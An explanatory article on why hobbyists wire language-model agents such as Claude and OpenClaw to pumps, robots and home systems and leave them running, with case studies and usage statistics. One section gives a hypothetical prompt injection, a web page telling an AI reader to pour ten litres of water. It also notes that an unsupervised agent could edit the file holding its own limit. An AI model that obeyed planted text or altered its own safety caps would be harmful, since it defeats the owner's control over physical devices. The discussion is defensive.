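# Why Hobbyists Connect Language Models to Hardware and Let Them Run Unattended

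## How does a language model come to run a device or work unattended?

A language model is a program that takes in text, and now usually images, and produces text in reply. It cannot open a valve or send an email unless other software acts on what it writes. Hobbyists have started writing that software themselves, using models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemma to water plants, sort mail and make phone calls. Some leave these systems running day and night with nobody watching. "Hobbyist" here means anyone who builds or runs such a system for their own use, interest or pleasure, including people who write software for a living.

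People call a language model an agent when it runs inside software that lets it take actions over many steps. This software, called an agent framework, stores notes, runs tools and controls when the model runs. Some builders write their own framework, and others install a ready-made one such as OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's computer.

Many of these projects use houseplants, which are cheap and change slowly. *Giving my houseplants an agent*, by the builder of Plantbot, adds that a real plant can die, which makes the project "a more honest test" than an agent that only moves data around.

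### One round of the loop

*The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a build log by someone preparing to grow plant tissue cultures, prints the trace of a single round. The builder had put a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, in charge of watching the room. Every 15 minutes a script on the Pi starts Claude and hands it a written task. The round then goes like this:

1. The framework sends the model a prompt containing the task, the standing rules and any notes from earlier rounds.
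2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the framework carries out. In the trace, Claude requested a command that fetches the latest sensor reading.
3. Ordinary code runs the command. The model never touches the sensor; the code does, and it got back 22.6°C and 40.5% humidity.
4. The framework adds this result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again. Claude's next output put the temperature in range and the humidity near its lower bound.
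5. Requests and results alternate until the model has no more requests. Claude saved a log entry for later rounds to read, and the script waited for the next quarter-hour.

The whole thing took six turns, 32 seconds and about six cents.

The sequence is the same whether the tool is a thermometer or a pump. A pump is an actuator, the engineering term for a part that changes the physical world, such as a motor, valve, heater or lock. The model requests a soil reading or watering in a short piece of text, and the code that receives the text operates the sensor or pump. This is a large part of why hobbyists can build these systems at all. Plantbot's builder lists a Pi, some cheap sensors, a language model and "a bunch of glue code".

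Something has to start each round. A chatbot waits for a person to type, and so does Plantbot, which lets visitors to its website write to the plant. *Clawrophyll* (samy_alxndr, 2026) presents a potted cedar with its own agent, which is triggered by voice. According to Edge Impulse's *Clawrophyll on device wake word detection using keyword spotting Arduino UNOQ*, a small model on the circuit board listens for the plant's name and wakes the much larger model in the cloud only when it hears it. An agent that works unattended needs a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model at intervals even when nobody has messaged it. The tissue-culture script is a very simple heartbeat. Its rounds cost money whether or not anything is happening. Claude logged that all was well in 52 of 61 rounds, which cost $7.42 in total.

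The model carries nothing over from one round to the next. An agent's continuity comes from its memory, which is usually a set of files that the framework saves and feeds back in. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so somebody has to choose what to keep. The model also has no independent way to check what it receives. For a while, a date-format bug meant that Claude's request for one hour of history on the Pi returned every reading since the machine had started, 497 rows instead of about 120. The bug didn't crash anything, and Claude kept reporting "one-hour" trends until the builder noticed the row count. The builder, who scored the rounds with Claude's help, marked all 61 as correct in the same build log, which is hard to reconcile with the false trends.

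The Pi also lost power during the build. The sensor server restarted by itself, but the agent didn't until the builder registered it as a service that starts when the Pi boots. An unattended agent needs something else to keep it running, usually a much simpler program.

Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, so a home system reaches it over the internet. Anyone can instead download an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 3, and run it without the developer's involvement. In *Hello World* (2026), a hobbyist in Chennai uses Gemma 3 to interpret webcam pictures of three potted plants, while an Arduino (a small programmable circuit board) reads the sensors and OpenClaw runs on a laptop. Another project, PlantMom, put Gemma 3 in full charge of a basil plant. Its builder wrote a long prompt that told the model to keep the plant alive and listed the commands it could use. *Comparing ‘AI’ for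 Basic Plant Care With Human Brown Thumbs* (2025) calls the outcome a dramatic failure. The grow light was on when it should have been off, the watering was erratic, and the basil died even though sensors, tools and instructions were all in place. This was one project with a model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

 

(The basil is a figure of speech. The recorded faults are in the lighting and the watering.)

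An agent can also gain tools while it runs. Deni Ellis Béchard, trying out the software for Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, forwarded some voice memos and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded a transcription program, installed it and saved the text to the desktop. Later, on request, it set up the software for making calls and phoned Béchard. Tools can also come packaged as a skill, a shareable bundle of instructions and code for a new task. Anyone who installs a skill is trusting its maker with both the instructions the model reads and the code the computer runs.

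### Sol, the tomato plant

In the best-known home project of this kind, Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, Idaho, put Claude in control of a tomato plant called Sol. The fullest account, the unofficial *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, dates the project from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. Sol is a borderline hobby project because it became the prototype for growing pods that DeVido's company, AutonCorp, now builds.

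The plant grew in a tent with a camera and sensors for air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and leaf temperature. Claude could turn on or off a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier. Claude ran about every 30 minutes, though some accounts give intervals as short as 15 minutes.

DeVido wrote the framework in Python. In *CLAUDE + SOL*, written under the name d33v33d0, he describes memory as the main difficulty, since 100 days of readings would overflow any context window. To solve this, he added a "sleep" tool. At the end of each round, Claude calls the tool with the length of time to wait before the next round and a summary of what it observed and did. The framework then keeps the summary and deletes everything else from that round.

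*Claude is growing a tomato plant*, by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, includes a screenshot of one watering decision. Claude compared moisture readings from two probes in the soil and chose to give the plant 200 ml. The readings arrived as text, Claude's reply requested the pump and an amount, and code ran the motor. The next readings in the loop would show whether the water had reached the roots. Daily water use rose from about 1,200 ml on Day 30 to 2,200 ml on Day 100, equivalent to an increase from six waterings of that size a day to eleven.

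The hardware then failed, and light, heat and airflow all stopped. The unofficial account dates the crash to Day 34 and attributes it to an Arduino recursion error, in which a routine keeps calling itself. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the announcement of a talk by DeVido, dates it to Day 30. In *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*, Vedhathiri reported on Day 38 that Claude had noticed the problem and stabilised the plant "within minutes", but the closing journal that Claude generated mentions 14 hours of darkness.

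Both figures can be right if the repair took minutes but began only after a 14-hour wait. In the unofficial account, Claude came "back online" to find every device off, which suggests that the agent had also been down and that nothing was watching the plant. Once the loop was running again, Claude turned on the light, mat and fan and ordered emergency water, and the drooping leaves recovered. Anthropic's announcement mentions a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovering from failures, but leaves open whether that program performed this restart, whether DeVido added it afterwards, or whether he restarted the system by hand.

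Sol survived and bore six to eight ripe tomatoes.

Accounts differ on how much of this happened without human help. DeVido's thread opens with "No human backup. No safety net." Anthropic, which sells Claude, advertised "zero human intervention", and *AI Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank ING, referred to "no human involvement". HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* claims only that no human took a direct part in the crop's daily care, which is narrower than its headline.

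Claude plausibly made the decisions while a person did some of the physical work. DeVido built the tent and wrote the software, and Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that he plants the seedlings before the AI takes over the watering. If water use climbed steadily between Day 30 and Day 100, the plant used roughly 120 litres in that time, which a person or a pipe had to supply. A photograph shows trellis netting around the fruit, which none of the six devices could have hung. DeVido's own description, "Just Claude making every decision," is compatible with a person doing these chores.

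The project also had only one plant, Sol, with no second plant on a timer and a moisture switch for comparison. It is good evidence that a loop of this kind can run for 100 days, but it provides little evidence that a language model gardens better than a timer.

### Two ways to limit a pump

Suppose a builder never wants a pump like Sol's to deliver more than 2,500 ml in a day. (The cap is an illustration, not a feature of DeVido's project.) The easy way to set this limit is to state it in the prompt, but a limit set this way is advisory and holds only if the model follows it.

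The other way is to put the arithmetic in the code that drives the pump. This creates an enforced limit, which applies whatever the model outputs. The code keeps a running total of the volume pumped. If the total is 2,400 ml and Claude requests another 200, the code calculates that 2,600 would be over the limit, leaves the motor off and returns a refusal. Claude reads the refusal like any other result.

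An advisory limit can fail because of a minor fault. The end-of-round summary might omit a watering, so the next round starts from the wrong total. Or a probe might slip out of the soil and read dry every time, so the model gives 200 ml in each of 48 daily rounds, a total of 9.6 litres a day. A sufficiently careful model might catch either mistake, but a limit enforced in code holds even if the mistake goes unnoticed.

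Where the code is stored matters, because the agent may be able to change it. The tissue-culture builder runs Claude with a setting that skips all requests for human permission, on the same Pi that holds the project's scripts, so the agent could edit the file containing the cap. One remedy is to put the limit in firmware, the program stored on a separate control board, provided the agent cannot reprogram the board too. samy_alxndr advertises "firmware-enforced limits" for the talking cedar. Plantbot's website shows an allowance of five waterings a day, but the same page describes the pump both as working and as "coming soon", so the allowance may not have prevented any watering yet.

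Enforced limits have weaknesses too. A cap of 1,500 ml would have suited Sol on Day 30 but left it short of water by Day 100. A cap in code also can't stop the pump if its relay sticks on, whereas a five-litre tank limits any spill to five litres. Béchard's friend planned to limit his OpenClaw agent's spending in a similar way, with a payment card preloaded with $100.

The difference between the two kinds of limit matters more when an agent reads text that strangers can write. The owner's rules, the sensor readings and the contents of any email or web page all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts to follow, which it sometimes gets wrong. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. For example, a page about tomato diseases might contain a line telling any AI reader to flush the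 soil with ten litres of water. The model might follow that line despite an advisory limit, but a cap in the pump's code would still hold the water to 2,500 ml.

### Three separate additions

Builders add control of physical devices, unsupervised operation, and access to accounts and the internet one at a time, and a system can have any of these without the others. Discussions of "autonomous agents" tend to treat all three as one.

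Plantbot's design gives Claude a pump, but Claude acts when a visitor writes to it. The tissue-culture agent worked alone through the night but had no actuator, so a bad decision about the room could only produce a bad log entry. Its unrestricted access to the Pi was a separate risk. Béchard's OpenClaw agent controlled no motor, but it could install software, handle files and place phone calls. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Scientific American, points out that such agents need to read their owner's files and use their owner's credentials to be useful.

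Which ones are combined matters more than how many there are. Sol combined a pump with unattended running, so a fault could last for hours before anyone or anything responded. But its reported inputs were sensor readings and camera pictures, which give a stranger little opportunity to insert an instruction. If the same loop were connected to an email account, anyone who knew the address could send text to the model that controls the pump.

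## Who builds these systems, and what made them possible?

The documented projects come mainly from three hobbies: building robots and gadgets, automating the home, and running open-source AI agents. The first two are much older than language models, and all three overlap a good deal. For example, the Chennai hobbyist with the three potted plants wired sensors to an Arduino, as makers have done for years, and then connected them to an OpenClaw agent.

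### Makers and hobby roboticists

Makers build electronics and machines for fun and publish instructions so others can copy them. The website Hackaday has collected such projects since 2004. Many robot builders use ROS 2, open-source software that connects a robot's sensors, motors and control programs, and they share what they learn on the Open Robotics forum.

Hugging Face, best known for hosting open-weight models, now also supplies hobbyists with robots. It maintains LeRobot, a free software library for controlling and training small robots, and in 2025 it launched a desktop robot called Reachy Mini as a kit. Reachy Mini has no limbs, but it can move its head, wiggle its antennas and hold a conversation. As Papp (2026) explains in *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI*, the conversation passes through four programs. One detects speech, another turns it into text,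 a language model writes a reply, and the last reads the reply aloud. The owner can swap any of them. The example setup uses a small open-weight model that runs at home, but an owner with a weak computer can have a stronger model write the replies over the internet and keep the other steps local.

Owners also share apps. One of them, *ReachyClaw*, lets an OpenClaw agent control the robot's speech and movement. It works equally well with an on-screen simulation of Reachy Mini, so people can try it without buying anything.

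*Working on a New AgenticROS Physical AI ROS Robot*, a builder's post on the Open Robotics forum, describes a robot that any of five agents can control, including OpenClaw and Claude. The software that connects them, AgenticROS, is free and has its own marketplace for skills. Other people have connected OpenClaw to a 3D-printed hand with 16 joints, using a USB camera to check its gestures, and to a Unitree G1 humanoid, according to humanoid.guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot*. A G1 costs more than most hobbyists can spend, so that project is weak evidence about what people do at home.

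### Home automation

Home Assistant is free software that Paulus Schoutsen started in 2013. It runs on a computer in the house and controls lights, heating, locks and speakers from many manufacturers. Its users write automations, which are rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

For a while, users could chat with a language model through Home Assistant, but the model couldn't operate any devices. Some users gave a model control anyway. In January 2024, an article about controlling Home Assistant with a language model drew more votes than any other on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Home Assistant opened its controls to language models that June, in version 2024.6, and cited user requests as the reason in a developer notice.

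Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* describes giving the model a short list of tools for operating devices and checking their state, the same commands that the built-in voice assistant already used. The model can switch on a lamp but can't write new automations or change the system's settings, and the owner chooses which devices it can access. At first only models from OpenAI and Google could control the home, while models running locally could only hold a conversation.

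The developers had concluded that no AI product for the home was yet "worth it", and they opened the controls so that users could look for a good use themselves. One user's automation runs whenever the song changes on a speaker. It sends the song's details to a model, asks whether it is country music, and skips the track if the answer starts with "yes". Without the model, the automation would need a list of every country band. An ordinary rule still determines when the model runs and what its answer can do, and a wrong answer affects only one song.

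### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Open-source agents had an earlier burst of popularity in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it choose one command after another, such as searching the web or writing a file. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a smaller program that kept a to-do list. In each round, it called a model once to do the top task, once to add new tasks based on the result, and once to reorder the list. Both programs often repeated the same steps while the user's bill grew. Early GPT-4's context window usually held only about 6,000 words, which left little room for a record of what the program had already tried.

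Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had spent 13 years on a software company, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history. On 24 November it was Warelay, a tool that sent and answered WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. In under four weeks, its description changed from a WhatsApp relay to a "Personal AI Assistant". The "Clawd" names were a pun on Claude, and Steinberger explained in the announcement of the final name that he dropped them after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider.

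A post on Hacker News in late January made it famous. Hobbyists began buying Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, because a separate machine can run day and night and keeps the agent away from the files on its owner's main computer. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mac minis sold out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought one and heard from a shop employee that they were "selling like hotcakes". Neither account includes sales figures.

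Shares in Raspberry Pi rose by as much as 42% over two days in February, and The Telegraph credited OpenClaw. Reuters, which Willison quotes alongside The Telegraph, also pointed to the chief executive's purchase of shares and reported that traders were unsure of the cause. The rally shows excitement about running agents on Pis, but it is little evidence of how many Pis were running them.

On 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. By then he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him, according to Fortune (2026). On his blog, steipete, Steinberger wrote that he wanted to make an agent "that even my mum can use" rather than build another large company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continuing support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported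 in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. OpenAI hired Steinberger but did not buy the project, although Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* calls this "an OpenAI acquisition".

The foundation took until July, and volunteers ran the software in the meantime. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes them as torn between keeping it an experimental hacker project and making it a tool companies could depend on.

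The foundation is an American non-profit whose stated aim is to be neutral ground for every model and laboratory. OpenAI is a major donor, though the University of Michigan gives more. Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs and, by OpenClaw's own account, still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones". OpenClaw is therefore formally independent, but an employee of one model company directs it. The licence gives some protection, since anyone may copy the code and continue developing it without him.

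OpenClaw 2.0 followed on the last weekend of August 2026. The project had published 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one because a plan to simplify installation had grown to include the rest of the program. The new installer looks for AI subscriptions and local models the user already has. The user does most of the remaining setup by talking to the agent.

By then the excitement had faded. In TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), Julio Franco describes a smaller, more committed group of users with a few routine jobs for their agents. Large companies had copied the idea in ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft Scout, which uses OpenClaw's code. People who want to host an agent themselves can choose Hermes, which Reddit users now often recommend to newcomers, or lighter programs such as zeroclaw and goclaw. Gavriel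 Cohen built another, NanoClaw, in response to worries about OpenClaw's security, according to Koetsier's *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*. Karpathy put its core at about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to read.

"Claw" has become a general word for an agent that runs on personal hardware, takes messages through chat apps and can schedule its own tasks. Franco's case for a decline is only an impression, because it rests on forum threads and a popular comment asking who still used OpenClaw. Development continues, as OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) came out in October and the project's documentation now includes a page comparing OpenClaw with Hermes.

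### Counting the users

GitHub, which hosts the code for most open-source projects, calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in its history (Cochran, 2026, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). None of the published figures shows how many people use it at home. The main figures come from OpenClaw's announcements and two papers. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies Reddit posts, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) covers Moltbook, a social network for agents.

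| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 370,000 GitHub stars, August 2026 | Ma and colleagues | Accounts that bookmarked the project, with or without installing it |
| 2 million visitors in a week, January 2026 | OpenClaw | Visitors, including the merely curious |
| 4.5 million new "claws" a week, July 2026 | OpenClaw | Undefined |
| 1.5 million Moltbook agents, January 2026 | *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* | Registered accounts, many per owner |
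| 1.1 million Reddit posts, 31 January to 26 April 2026 | Ma and colleagues | Posts and comments containing one of the project's names |
| 933 contributors to version 2.0, August 2026 | OpenClaw | Contributors to that release, 569 of them new to the project |
| Nearly 30,000 sign-ups for ClawCon events, over five months | OpenClaw | Registrations for 34 events in 16 countries |

Researchers at the security company Wiz traced the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site had no limit on sign-ups. The 17,000 figure is the closest thing here to a headcount, but it includes only people whose agents joined one website in its first days.

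If each of the 4.5 million weekly "claws" were a new person, OpenClaw would gain 234 million users in a year at that rate, which is hard to reconcile with a top-voted comment asking who was still using it. The number may include repeat installations, several agents per owner, company deployments and automated tests. The same doubt applies to the "millions of installations" that *Agents Unleashed* reports from the first few days, when the website had only 2 million visitors.

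Ma and colleagues used a language model to pick out first-person accounts of using OpenClaw, or trying to, from 1.1 million Reddit posts. It kept 187,479, about one in six. The number of people who wrote them could be smaller, because one enthusiast can write dozens of such posts.

A count of contributors may include agents. Ben Welsh runs an OpenClaw agent named Kip on a Raspberry Pi in New York, and Kip has its own GitHub account. In September 2026, OpenClaw accepted a small display fix from that account and gave Kip the community title "Clawtributor", according to *The Clawtributor* (2026), a post under Kip's name.

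### What lowered the barrier

Until recently, anyone who wanted a robot arm to move had to write code for it. That meant learning the manufacturer's commands and often working out the joint angles that would bring the gripper to a given point. Language models can now do much of this. The forum post *Controlling the Nero Robotic Arm with OpenClaw* includes the instructions that an agent reads before it writes a program for that arm. The owner describes a movement in plain language, and the agent writes and runs a Python script. The instructions tell the model to enable the arm before switching modes, to wait a second before and after the switch, and to check that one movement has finished before starting the next. A beginner would otherwise learn these details when the arm failed to move or moved at the wrong time.

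Claude decided on each of Sol's waterings, but a finished script can repeat a movement without a model. Someone who could not have written the script may also be unable to tell whether it is safe. The Nero instructions call for a warning to clear the workspace and begin with small movements, but this is only advisory.

The best measurement of how much models help comes from an experiment at Anthropic, in which two teams programmed a robot dog, one with Claude and one without. The team with Claude completed more tasks, took about half as long, and was the only one to get close to making the dog fetch a ball by itself. With only two teams, differences between the people could explain part of the gap, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude. There seems to be no comparable test of hobbyists working at home.

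Models also do the installation work needed before a robot can run. The Hugging Face researcher put OpenClaw on a new Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robotics and AI, explained that the goal was to work on applications for Reachy Mini, and told the agent to set itself up. The researcher was delighted with the result, but had over 20 years' experience with Linux, the board's operating system, and could presumably have fixed any mistakes. A newcomer would get the same help but lack the experience to fix them.

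Hardware has become cheap too. An engineer writing for the software company SEP wanted an agent that could make musubi, a Japanese rice snack, and built it an SO-101 arm, an open design that works with LeRobot. The electronics cost around $100, but the builder also needs a laptop and access to a 3D printer to make the frame. The engineer exaggerates the change by saying that a year or two earlier such a project required a robotics degree, a university lab and a $50,000 industrial arm. Hobbyists could buy small motorised arms long before then, though they were harder to teach.

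The other way to avoid writing the code is to teach the robot by demonstration. Rules for handling sticky rice are hard to write, so the engineer planned to show the arm what to do. In a typical LeRobot setup, a person guides the arm through a task many times while the computer records camera images and joint positions. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. A language model can choose which learned movement to run, but the movements come from the demonstrations.

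### Who takes part

The people who publish detailed accounts tend to have technical jobs. DeVido is a web developer, the musubi builder is a software engineer, and the Jetson owner does machine-learning research. They may not be typical of builders, since people who got an agent running by following a video, or whose project failed in the first week, have less reason to publish an account.

Six of the ten women interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) had no programming experience before they built or modified their own AI companions. The women were aged 19 to 37, and nine described the agent as a romantic partner. Some had only added memory files to an ordinary chatbot app, while others had connected several models in systems of their own. The companions used the same kinds of memory, tools and heartbeats as other agents.

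The interviewees had all posted publicly about their companions, and the researchers picked people who had customised a system and kept up a relationship with it. The six-in-ten figure therefore can't be generalised to the wider hobby. The study does include people whom robot forums and GitHub statistics would miss almost completely.

The OpenClaw foundation claims more broadly that many of the software's users had never written code before. It gives no number for them, and its large figures mix hobbyists with companies, since Nvidia and Microsoft both build business products on the software. The foundation also mentions thousands of people whose first code contribution to any project was to OpenClaw, which at least suggests that newcomers change the program as well as run it.

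No survey appears to have sampled the people who build these systems at home as a group. Their ages, incomes and countries are unknown, as is the share who leave an agent running overnight. There is no public count of Home Assistant households that let a language model operate a device, or of how many of those devices are locks and heaters rather than lamps.

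## What do people say they want from an agent of their own?

In the largest study of OpenClaw's users so far, Ma and colleagues sorted 73,093 Reddit posts by what the writer seemed to care about. The most common concern, in 19.9% of posts, was autonomy, meaning the user's freedom to pursue their own goals while the agent does the work. Dependability came next at 19.8%, then affordability at 14.0%. Some of the study's percentages are easy to misread.

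### Sorting the posts

The 73,093 posts come from 187,479 first-person accounts that a language model selected from 1.1 million posts. In a trial on 50 posts, nine in ten of those the model kept were genuine first-person accounts, but it rejected about a fifth of the genuine ones.

GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, then picked one passage from each remaining post and labelled which of 21 human values it concerned, which part of the agent the writer was discussing, whether the writer had got what they valued, and any consequence they reported. "I have literally paid money that I cannot use" is an example of affordability, and "I want my Mac back!" of autonomy. This step removed more than half of the 187,479 posts, many because they expressed no clear value. Someone who mentioned using OpenClaw without praising or criticising it would probably not appear in the results.

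Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts. They agreed with it about the value 94% of the time, and about whether the writer had got that value 99% of the time. This was an easy test, because the checkers saw the model's label before deciding, and a box left blank counted as agreement. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to refine the labelling rules. The model did much worse on rare values. Its macro-F1, a score that weights every value equally however rare it is, was 0.635 out of 1. So the figures for common values such as autonomy are more trustworthy than those for rare ones such as calmness.

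### What the percentages mean

The ranking depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the values. "Resource stewardship", which mostly means not wasting tokens (the fragments of text that model companies charge for), is similar to affordability and accounts for another 8.9% of posts. Together the two make up 22.9%, more than autonomy or dependability alone. When the researchers combined all 21 values into six groups, the groups for autonomy, dependability and cost each accounted for roughly a quarter of the posts.

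They called a value "met" when the passage described it as supported, which happened in 54.6% of posts overall. The rate varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | What the posts concern | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and wellbeing while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Money, tokens and other resources | 47.9% |
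| Dependable operation | Whether the agent works, and whether the user can repair it | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent can access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can get the agent working at all | 42.8% |

The model marked a value as unmet when the writer felt it was under threat or asked for a missing protection, as well as when harm had occurred, so the 44.4% is not evidence that more than half of users had suffered a breach of privacy or security. Only about a third of the posts on limits to access reported any consequence. The researchers read some of these by hand and found that the writers were mostly describing access they had granted, not damage they had suffered.

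Of the 44,767 posts that reported a consequence, 1,026 were about exposure to risk, which means actual or expected harm to the writer's data or systems. The value was met in 10.7% of those 1,026 posts, presumably because a precaution had worked. The category's definition almost guarantees a low figure, because a post about losing data is nearly always a complaint, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. It also isn't directly comparable with the table, because it comes only from posts that reported a consequence.

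The 77.3% may be inflated for a related reason, which is that the model had to choose one value per post. Someone whose agent pays for their parking as instructed is likely to describe what they can now do, which counts as autonomy, while a post about an agent that forgot to pay would most obviously be labeled dependability. Successes would then collect in one group and failures in the other, even when the task was the same. Ma and colleagues adjusted for which parts of the agent people were discussing, and autonomous operation was still 17 percentage points above what they expected. That adjustment doesn't remove this problem, though, so the gap between autonomy and dependability is probably smaller than it looks.

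The researchers also had no reliable way to tell which posts came from the same person, so every percentage is a share of posts rather than people. Redditors aren't typical of all users, and the data cover only the first three months under the OpenClaw name. Some of the writers were plainly running businesses, and a few may have been advertising. Two of the 24 quotations chosen to illustrate the hand-read themes recommend the same alternative, written both times as "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". Both might come from happy customers, but they read like promotion, which the screening was supposed to remove.

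For *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw, which avoids the problem of repeat posters. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.85 for statements about its advantages, such as making tasks more efficient, 3.21 for concern about privacy and 2.94 for distrust. Those who found OpenClaw more useful, intelligent or personal tended to like it more and to intend to keep using it, while those who worried about privacy or risk tended to distrust it. So users can be quite worried and still want to continue. But 42% of the sample were students and another 21% were academics or researchers, and Du didn't separate use at home from use at work.

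### More access and less to remember

Ma and colleagues also read 240 passages by hand to see how people described their experiences. In the 40 passages from the autonomy group, they noticed that users kept giving their agents more access. One user was arranging a phone number for an agent, and then a debit card. Another, who had no coding knowledge, asked how to let OpenClaw open programs and search the web as other people's agents did.

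Forty passages from the group with the most satisfied writers are weak evidence for a general habit, and the researchers couldn't follow any one person over time. Other users in the study had decided on limits before they started, for example by putting the agent on a rented server, away from their own files. Still, wanting an agent to do more predictably leads to wider access, because an agent has to read a calendar to warn anyone about a clash.

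In the same hand-read passages, people seemed to gain time more than better results. They wrote about no longer having to do a job themselves, and seldom claimed that the agent did it better. But across all posts that reported a consequence, people wrote about whether the task got done, and how well, more than three times as often as they wrote about time.

The jobs are often small. One Reddit user had OpenClaw write a script that pays for parking at the times when the user used to get tickets. A household in TechRadar's *10 wild things people are building with OpenClaw* has a meal plan for all of 2026, with shopping lists sorted by shop and aisle, a note of which evenings will be good for grilling, and a reminder on mornings when somebody needs to buy food. It saves an estimated hour a week. In *openclaw my automation setup*, a developer who automated parts of his life sees little value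 in having an agent book flights or hotels. He wanted a message the evening before checkout with the time and any instructions, and a warning if a trip had a night with no hotel.

These people have mostly handed over the work of remembering something at the right moment. A chatbot that waits for a question can't help with that, because the person would have to remember to ask. An agent with a heartbeat, or a script on a timer, can act without a prompt.

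Estimates of time saved usually leave out the time spent on the agent. If the meal planner took 15 hours to set up, it would need 15 weeks to save that much time, and longer if it ever broke. One user in the Reddit study switched from running OpenClaw at home to a paid hosting service "and my weekends came back", presumably because they no longer spent them looking after the agent.

### Learning, fun and an audience

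Neither study was designed to find out whether people run agents for fun. The 21 values on Ma and colleagues' list don't include curiosity, learning or enjoyment. GPT-5 mini could propose other values, but its instructions ruled out emotions, and the researchers excluded the 704 posts with proposed values from the analysis. Du asked about efficiency and productivity but not enjoyment. But builders constantly mention curiosity, learning and enjoyment in their own accounts.

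Some people want an agent so they can learn how agents work. *A Week with OpenClaw* (2026), by a self-described tech tinkerer, states this most directly: "The real value was learning, not automating." The tinkerer found no task that justified the trouble but gained practical experience of models, agents and their limits. For someone who wants to learn, the week can be a success even if the agent does nothing useful.

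Curiosity also motivated the Hugging Face researcher who let OpenClaw set itself up on a Jetson rather than risk a work laptop. Much of the pleasure the researcher describes came from asking for something in ordinary words and seeing it done. At first the agent transcribed the researcher's voice messages through a paid OpenAI service. When the researcher asked for a cheaper way and mentioned a speech-recognition model called Parakeet, the agent built a small transcription program around it, tested it and started using it. It also found that the Jetson had too little storage and listed drives to buy. One midnight, when the researcher was still sending it tasks, the agent told the researcher to go to bed because everything would be ready by morning. Federico Viticci, who edits the Apple news site MacStories, called his OpenClaw agent "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI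 in a while" in a post that Scientific American quotes.

Some hobbyists don't claim that their projects are productive. *Meet Grasso the Yard Robot* describes a robot made from a bucket out of a neighbour's skip, an old toaster, a broken watering can and a webcam with a googly eye. It cost perhaps $200. One open-weight model describes the webcam's pictures, and a second model then chooses from a short list of actions, such as turning left, telling a joke or having a "deep thought". Everything runs on a small computer inside the bucket, so it takes about four minutes to describe one picture, and the robot can't hear anybody. It also mistakes blurry sticks in the garden for dogs.

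Grasso would be a hopeless assistant, but its maker built it for other reasons. The maker loved the junkyard robots of 1980s films, had been reading science fiction narrated by robots, and wanted a project to share with a daughter who was now old enough to contribute ideas. The maker also liked the idea of an "independent" robot, and some people build mainly for the agent's own sake. Grasso had to be ready for a party at NYC Resistor, a shared workshop in New York, where it greeted guests in the lift. At the last minute the daughter suggested adding to the prompt that the world would end the next day, so Grasso spent the evening telling guests it was sorry that none of them would live to see tomorrow. The maker later published the code for other people to adapt.

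Software builders also care about having an audience. The developer with the travel assistant has released many of its components for others to use. OpenClaw keeps a public gallery of users' posts, where one person shows off the "first home" he bought for his agent and another explains how he taught agents to draw diagrams. The gallery shows that people like to display what they have made, but it is a poor guide to how well the software works, because people don't submit agents that broke. Published accounts in general will overrepresent this motive, because anyone who writes one has chosen to show the project to strangers.

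### Keeping data at home

Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, written a year after the project opened its controls to language models, makes the fullest case for keeping AI local. It argues that people should control their homes and the data those homes produce, and should be free to do without AI altogether. Owners who want AI can choose a model that runs in the house or one in the cloud. By default, the older voice assistant handles simple commands such as "turn on the kitchen light" and passes the model only what it can't understand. Owners can also deny the model access to anything critical.

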